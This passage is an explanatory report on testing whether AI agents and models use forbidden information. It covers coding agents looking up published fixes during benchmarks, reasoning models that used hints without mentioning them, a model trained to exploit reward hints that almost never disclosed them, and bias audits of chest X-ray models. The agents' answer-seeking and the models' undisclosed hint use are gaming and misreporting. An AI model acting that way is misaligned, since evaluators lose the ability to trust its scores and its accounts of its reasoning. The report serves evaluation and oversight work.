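Even within a test, it can be hard to judge whether looking something up is cheating. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to reconstruct a program for drawing realistic images. It searched for related problems and found a well-known small program on its author's website, which had inspired the task but was not the answer. Adams and colleagues did not think this was clearly cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is a central skill in software engineering.

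Researchers define cheating differently. Gui counts ordinary browsing of a project's full history as honest work. Gui also allows a model to reproduce a fix from memory, because that knowledge was in the model before the run began. Ludwig and colleagues count both as violations. The same run could therefore be clean in one study and an attempt at cheating in the other, so the two studies' rates are not comparable.

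Examiners should decide what to forbid based on what the score is meant to measure. A test of whether an agent can fix a new bug has to block access to the published fix, because a new bug would not have one. A test of how well an agent uses everything available to a working programmer can allow web access, as Jain acknowledges, as long as nobody reads the score as a measure of unaided problem-solving. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other examiners ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts. The two setups measure different things, even though their scores carry the same name.

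It is less clear whether an agent can break a rule nobody stated. The definition AISI uses covers actions outside the scope of the task as well as actions the rules explicitly prohibit. The definition of solution contamination also depends on what the examiner intended, not what the prompt said. Both definitions are reasonable for deciding whether a score is valid, because a copied repair is equally weak evidence of skill whether or not the agent knew that copying was forbidden.

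The rule has to be explicit before anyone can decide whether the agent disobeyed it. Most of the attempts that Ludwig and colleagues counted disappeared once the prompt prohibited them, so most were not defiance of a clear instruction. The attempts that remained are stronger evidence of a fault in the model. Adams and colleagues argue for stating the rule even if it doesn't stop the behaviour, because the developer can then fairly penalize an agent that breaks it.

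A rule can also prohibit too much. In one of its cybersecurity tests, CAISI had told agents not to look up any additional details about a security flaw. But its staff thought it reasonable for an agent to download and inspect the program's source code, as human researchers do, so they rewrote the rule to allow this while still banning published analyses of the flaw and ready-made attacks. Under the old wording, an obedient agent would have given up a legitimate method that a less obedient one could use, and their scores would have differed partly because they interpreted the rule differently.

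## Testing whether a trained system uses forbidden data

Deleting a field, penalizing its use or editing a model's representation may not work, so the finished system still needs testing. The table lists five kinds of test, roughly from weakest to strongest. One exception to the order is that a positive result from flipping an input proves more than a successful probe does, even though probing comes later in the table.

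| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare outputs across groups | The groups get different results or different errors | Whether the system used the attribute or the groups differ in other ways |
| Flip the attribute in the input | The output depends on that field | Any use of proxies |
| Train a probe to predict the attribute from the model's internal representation | The model encodes the attribute | Whether the output depends on it |
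| Change the representation and watch the output | The output depends on what changed | Whether the change affected only the attribute |
| Test where the training correlation is missing or reversed | The system relied on the correlation | Other correlations that the test data left intact |

### Comparing groups

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared the error rates of chest X-ray models across groups of patients. It found that the models were more likely to label ill patients as healthy if the patients belonged to under-served groups.

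A gap like this can arise without any use of race, because groups of patients also differ in age and in how common each disease is. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested this by resampling their test data until the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same rates of disease. Before resampling, a model trained on data from a Stanford hospital wrongly labelled as "no finding" 23% of Black patients' scans that did have a finding, compared with 20% for White patients. After resampling, the figure was 20% for both, but the model still detected fluid around the lungs in only 72% of scans of affected Black patients, compared with 78% for White and 80% for Asian patients.

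Chance can also produce a gap, especially when the data contains several scans of each patient. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any remaining difference was accidental. A test that treated every scan as independent still reported a significant difference in false positives 52% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Resampling whole patients reduced these spurious findings to 5%.

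Comparing groups can also miss real use, as it would with the retailer that hid its use of pregnancy status.

### Flipping an input and asking the model

Flipping the attribute works better with language models than with X-rays, because an examiner can add forbidden information to a prompt and compare the answers with and without it. The test doesn't help with an X-ray, which has no race field to flip.

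*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested whether models disclose the hints they use. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had probably used the hint, so they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

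They also trained a model in environments that rewarded it for exploiting hints to wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Rates may differ for models newer than these, which date from early 2025, but the experiment shows why a model's own account is weak evidence. A mention of the forbidden data in the model's reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one doesn't show that the model didn't use the data.

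### When a probe succeeds but the output does not depend on the attribute

To train a probe, an examiner freezes the model and fits a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the model's internal representation. Accurate predictions are not enough to show that the model uses the attribute.

Suppose a disease model turns each X-ray into two numbers, a and b. Let D be 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and let G be 1 for patients in one group and −1 for those in the other. After training, a = D + G and b = D − G. The table shows a probe and two possible final layers, called even and tilted.

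| Patient | a | b | Probe: a − b | Even model: a + b | Tilted model: a + b/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ill, group 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Healthy, group 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Healthy, group 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The probe identifies everyone's group perfectly, but the even model's output is the same for both groups because G cancels out. The tilted model's output depends on the group. Both models have the same internal representation, so no probe of that representation can tell them apart.

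Glocker and colleagues found that a probe can predict race even from a network that was not trained on X-rays. A probe of their X-ray disease model predicted race with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the group. A probe of a network trained only on everyday photographs did almost as well, at 0.77 to 0.79, and a probe of a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. They concluded that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the information.

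A probe's failure to find forbidden data is informative only if the probe is at least as flexible as the model's later layers. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE to erase demographic information from a chest X-ray model's representation. A linear probe could then predict sex with an AUC of only 0.68, but a probe with one hidden layer still reached 0.99.

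Requiring several detectors to agree can reduce false alarms but miss weak shortcuts. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 12 detectors on artificial representations. Three reported a shortcut every time in data that had none. Requiring at least 7 detectors to agree removed the false alarms, but would have missed a weak shortcut that only 5 detected.

The main evidence that encoding matters comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. For each model, they measured how well a probe predicted the attribute and how much more often the model missed disease in one group than in another. The rates of missed disease differed by as much as 30 percentage points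 between age groups.

Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that predicted "no finding", 0.71 for race in models that detected fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in models that detected a collapsed lung. These correlations are more informative than a single successful probe, but they don't establish that the encoding caused the gaps, because a training setting could separately strengthen the encoding and widen the gap. Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode an attribute without using it.

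### Changing the representation

An examiner can test for use more directly by altering the attribute inside the model. In the example, adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b changes only the information about the group. The even model's output stays the same, while the tilted model's rises by 0.5. Setting a to zero would be a poor test, because a also carries information about the disease, so both models' outputs would change.

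*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 230,697 X-rays from the Boston hospital. The researchers removed from six foundation models' representations whatever a linear model could use to predict an attribute, then retrained a simple disease classifier and measured how far its AUC fell.

| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Average fall in the classifier's AUC |
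|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The fall depended mainly on how closely the attribute was associated with the finding the model was meant to detect, and hardly at all on how strongly the model encoded the attribute. Kim and colleagues concluded that encoding an attribute is separate from using it.

Their measure can fail to detect that a model uses an attribute. The tilted model's output depends on G, but its AUC would be 1 with or without G. It already ranks every ill patient above every healthy one, and a model retrained without G would do the same. A fall in accuracy shows how much performance depended on the attribute, just as the fall in an agent's score in a sealed environment shows how much the score depended on published answers. To measure use, an examiner has to compare each patient's output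 before and after the change.

Askari and Golnari looked at errors instead, and their results suggest that age information did affect decisions. They trained small networks on representations from two foundation models, before and after erasing sex, race and age together. Before erasure, the networks wrongly labeled ill patients under 40 "no finding" more often than ill patients in the largest age group. Erasure reduced this gap from 17 to 5 percentage points for one foundation model and from 14 to 10 for the other, while AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. For one model, the gap between Black and White patients fell from about 10 points to 4, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change. For the other, that gap barely changed.

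Kim and colleagues found that removing race left the racial gap in AUC almost unchanged, at about 0.07. This need not conflict with Askari and Golnari's result, because they measured errors at a fixed cut-off, while AUC measures how well a model ranks patients within a group. The gap of 0.07 may also be largely due to chance. Because it is the difference between the best and worst of four groups, it can never be negative, so a confidence interval above zero is weak evidence that the gap is real. On X-rays from the same hospital, Lotfinia and colleagues found a typical racial difference of 0.060, when chance alone would produce 0.046.

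### Detecting and repairing proxy use

When the model is a readable program, an examiner can test every step. Datta and colleagues developed an algorithm that checks each expression in a program, such as a branch of a decision tree or a group of terms in a sum, and reports those whose association and influence both exceed the thresholds. They proved that it finds every proxy use that consists of a single expression of the kinds it searches.

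A person then decides which cases are unacceptable, and a repair algorithm removes those as follows:

1. It lists the expressions in and around the offending step.
2. For each, it finds the constant that could replace it with the least damage to accuracy.
3. It keeps the replacements that bring the association or the influence below its threshold, and applies the least damaging one.
4. It searches the program again and repeats until no unacceptable case remains.

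The masked retailer advertises to two groups: customers who pass its check for vitamins and lotion and look at advertisements, and customers who fail the check and don't look at advertisements. If 20% of customers pass, a repair that replaces the check with "no" keeps the same decision for the other 80%. The repaired program doesn't use pregnancy, but it advertises only to people who don't look at advertisements. A repair is therefore only as sensible as the accuracy measure used to choose it.

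Datta and colleagues tested the algorithms on their income model. Repair removed the new proxy for marital status and left most of the decision tree unchanged. To check detection against a known answer, they inserted a tree that predicted pupils' alcohol use at random positions in a tree that predicted their grades. The detection algorithm found the inserted tree every time. The share of predictions changed by repair rose in proportion to the inserted proxy's influence.

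The method needs access to the program, representative data and an operator who isn't trying to evade detection. It is also limited by running time, which grows in proportion to the amount of data for decision trees. For logistic regression, the number of groups of terms to check grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Breaking the training correlation

The tests so far check whether a model could use an attribute, or whether its output changes under an artificial intervention. Testing a model on data where the correlation is missing or reversed shows what happens to patients. Suppose the example models classify a patient as ill if the output is above 1.5. The tilted model detects illness in group 1 and misses it in group 2, so it detects 90% of cases in a hospital where 90% of ill patients belong to group 1, but only 10% in a hospital where 10% do. The even model detects every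 case in both hospitals.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained models to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays. They varied how strongly age was correlated with the condition and how much information about age the models encoded. To vary the correlation, they used the original data, in which patients with the condition were about 3 years older on average, a version with an 11-year difference, and a version in which prevalence did not differ by age. To vary the encoding, they rewarded or penalized information about age during training, in 125 runs for each dataset.

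With the 11-year difference, models that encoded age more strongly tended to be less fair, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.22 in the original data, and there was no significant relationship in the balanced data. Among models that encoded age equally well, performance differed by 47% per decade of age for those trained on the biased data and by 1.6% for those trained on the balanced data. The same amount of encoding can therefore be harmful or harmless, depending on the correlation in the training data.

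The other cases gave mixed results. Among models that detected an enlarged heart, those that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (a correlation of 0.47), and some models were fairer than the original without being less accurate. A model that recognised acne encoded age strongly, and its errors differed greatly by age, but changing the encoding had no systematic effect on fairness, so something other than an age shortcut was probably causing those differences.

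An examiner who can train extra models but cannot change the audited one can use a less demanding comparison. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) train one disease model on balanced data and another model to predict the attribute. They then rank image regions by their importance to each of these models and to the audited one. If the audited model's ranking is closer to the attribute predictor's than to the balanced model's, it may be using a shortcut. This evidence is correlational, but it shows which parts of the image to examine.

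Testing a model on data from a new hospital also shows whether a correlation in its training data still holds. Yang and colleagues found several training methods that nearly closed the gaps between groups at the original hospital with little loss of AUC. When they tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere, those that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair on the new data in 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute. In 3 others, fairness in the two settings had a weak positive correlation.

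In a comparison covering 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the attribute most weakly gave smaller gaps on new data than choosing the model that had been fairest at the original hospital. This supports the view that encoding carries a risk, though equipment, patients and image labelling also differ at a new hospital. One model trained at Stanford had no gap between the sexes there but a gap of 3.2 percentage points in Boston. Its rate of missed illness rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, but these increases do not show whether the model used sex.

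### What would settle the dispute over X-rays

Lotfinia and colleagues offer another explanation for many racial gaps: hospitals apply the same cut-off to everyone. They tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. No model showed a significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital, but false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at the Boston hospital, typically by 12 per 100 scans without the finding, and in 54 at the Stanford hospital, typically by 6. Groups with fewer false positives tended to have more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model wrongly flagged 13% of scans of Hispanic patients and detected 50% of their findings, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients.

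This pattern suggests that one group's scores are higher overall, so a hospital could address the difference by adjusting the cut-off. The pattern was much the same when the underlying image network had random weights, so it can't depend on what that network had learned about race.

But a shared cut-off doesn't explain why the scores differ. The tilted model has an AUC of 1 in both groups, but at a cut-off of 1.5 it misses illness only in group 2. This is the pattern that Lotfinia and colleagues describe, and the tilted model produces it by using the group. A random network also preserves some information about race, which the classifier trained on top of it could use. Lotfinia and colleagues state that their tests do not identify the cause of a difference. The tests also do not prove that AUC is equal across groups, because a typical test in Boston could detect only differences above about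 0.08.

The evidence supports a limited conclusion. Encoding alone doesn't show reliance, and some gaps come from differences between patients. Yet the experiments of Brown and colleagues show that models can rely on age and probably on race when the training data encourages it. To decide the matter for a particular model, an examiner would need to:

- change only the racial information in its representation, keep its final layers fixed and measure how each patient's score moves;
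- retrain it on data where race and disease are unrelated, and on data where their relationship is reversed;
- compare the versions within one hospital, on patients matched for age, type of scan and severity of disease;
- use diagnoses that do not come from the same possibly biased records as the training labels.

If the scores barely moved and the versions made the same errors, the remaining gap would have to come from something other than race. None of these studies does all of this. The hardest part is changing racial information without changing signs of disease, because both may depend on the same features of the image.

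### Testing whether excluded data was used in training

When a model is forbidden to train on a dataset, such as a benchmark or a set of private records, the examiner tests whether it did. The dataset's owner can prepare for this test by adding a random marker string before releasing the data. The examiner later measures how well the model predicts the marker, compared with 999 other strings generated the same way but never released. If the model never saw the marker, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will predict the marker better than all the other strings.

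The false-alarm rate is therefore known exactly, but the rate of missed cases is not. The test can miss a case because the developer trained on a copy without the marker, or because the model saw the marker too few times to learn it. A positive result shows only that the marker was in the training data. The marker could have come from a web page that quoted it but contained none of the protected records.

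Membership inference needs no marker. It relies on the fact that models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. Askari and Golnari used a strong version of the test on small classifiers built on frozen X-ray models. They trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of the patients, so for each scan they could compare the confidence of the classifiers that had trained on it with that of the rest.

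The table gives results for the most and least revealing of their main classifiers on the Stanford data. The AUC here measures how well the test separates scans that were used in training from scans that were not.

| Classifier | AUC of the test | Training scans detected with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Network with a hidden layer, on RAD-DINO | 0.907 | 12.4% |
| Linear, on BiomedCLIP | 0.568 | 0.5% |

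Even in the better case, the test misses almost 88% of the training scans at this false-alarm rate. It is more useful for checking whether a whole dataset was used. Among 1,000 scans that were not used in training, the test should flag about 1. If all 1,000 were used, it should flag about 124 in the better case but only about 5 in the worse one. With a larger sample, even the smaller difference would be clear, as long as the false-alarm rate was accurate.

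How easily a test can detect that a model used forbidden data depends on how the model was trained. For the network built on RAD-DINO, the test's AUC was 0.907 after 30 passes through the training data and 0.694 after 5, although the network was equally accurate at diagnosis in both cases. A developer can therefore use excluded data and leave little trace, so a negative result is weak evidence of compliance. Patients with unusual findings were the easiest to detect.

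These error rates came from an unusually favourable setting, because the researchers could train hundreds of comparison models. An outsider testing a large commercial model usually can't. Comparing the model's confidence on the suspect records with its confidence on other records is risky, since it may be less confident about the others only because they are newer or about a different subject.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

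Tests before deployment can also fail because the people in the data differ from those the system will meet. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), an MIT Technology Review investigation, describes such a case. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications city staff should investigate for errors or fraud. The model's 15 features did not include applicants' gender or nationality. Its designers also left out postcodes because they could act as proxies.

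The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. When staff compared groups, they found that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. They gave some training cases more weight to correct this, and the gap nearly disappeared in their tests.

In 2023 the city piloted the model on new applications, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. This was the first test on ordinary applicants, since the earlier tests had used people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate. The pilot showed that the correction had not carried over to new applications, and the city abandoned the project that November. The results do not show whether the model had inferred nationality or gender from the permitted features, because comparing groups cannot distinguish this from other differences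 between applicants.
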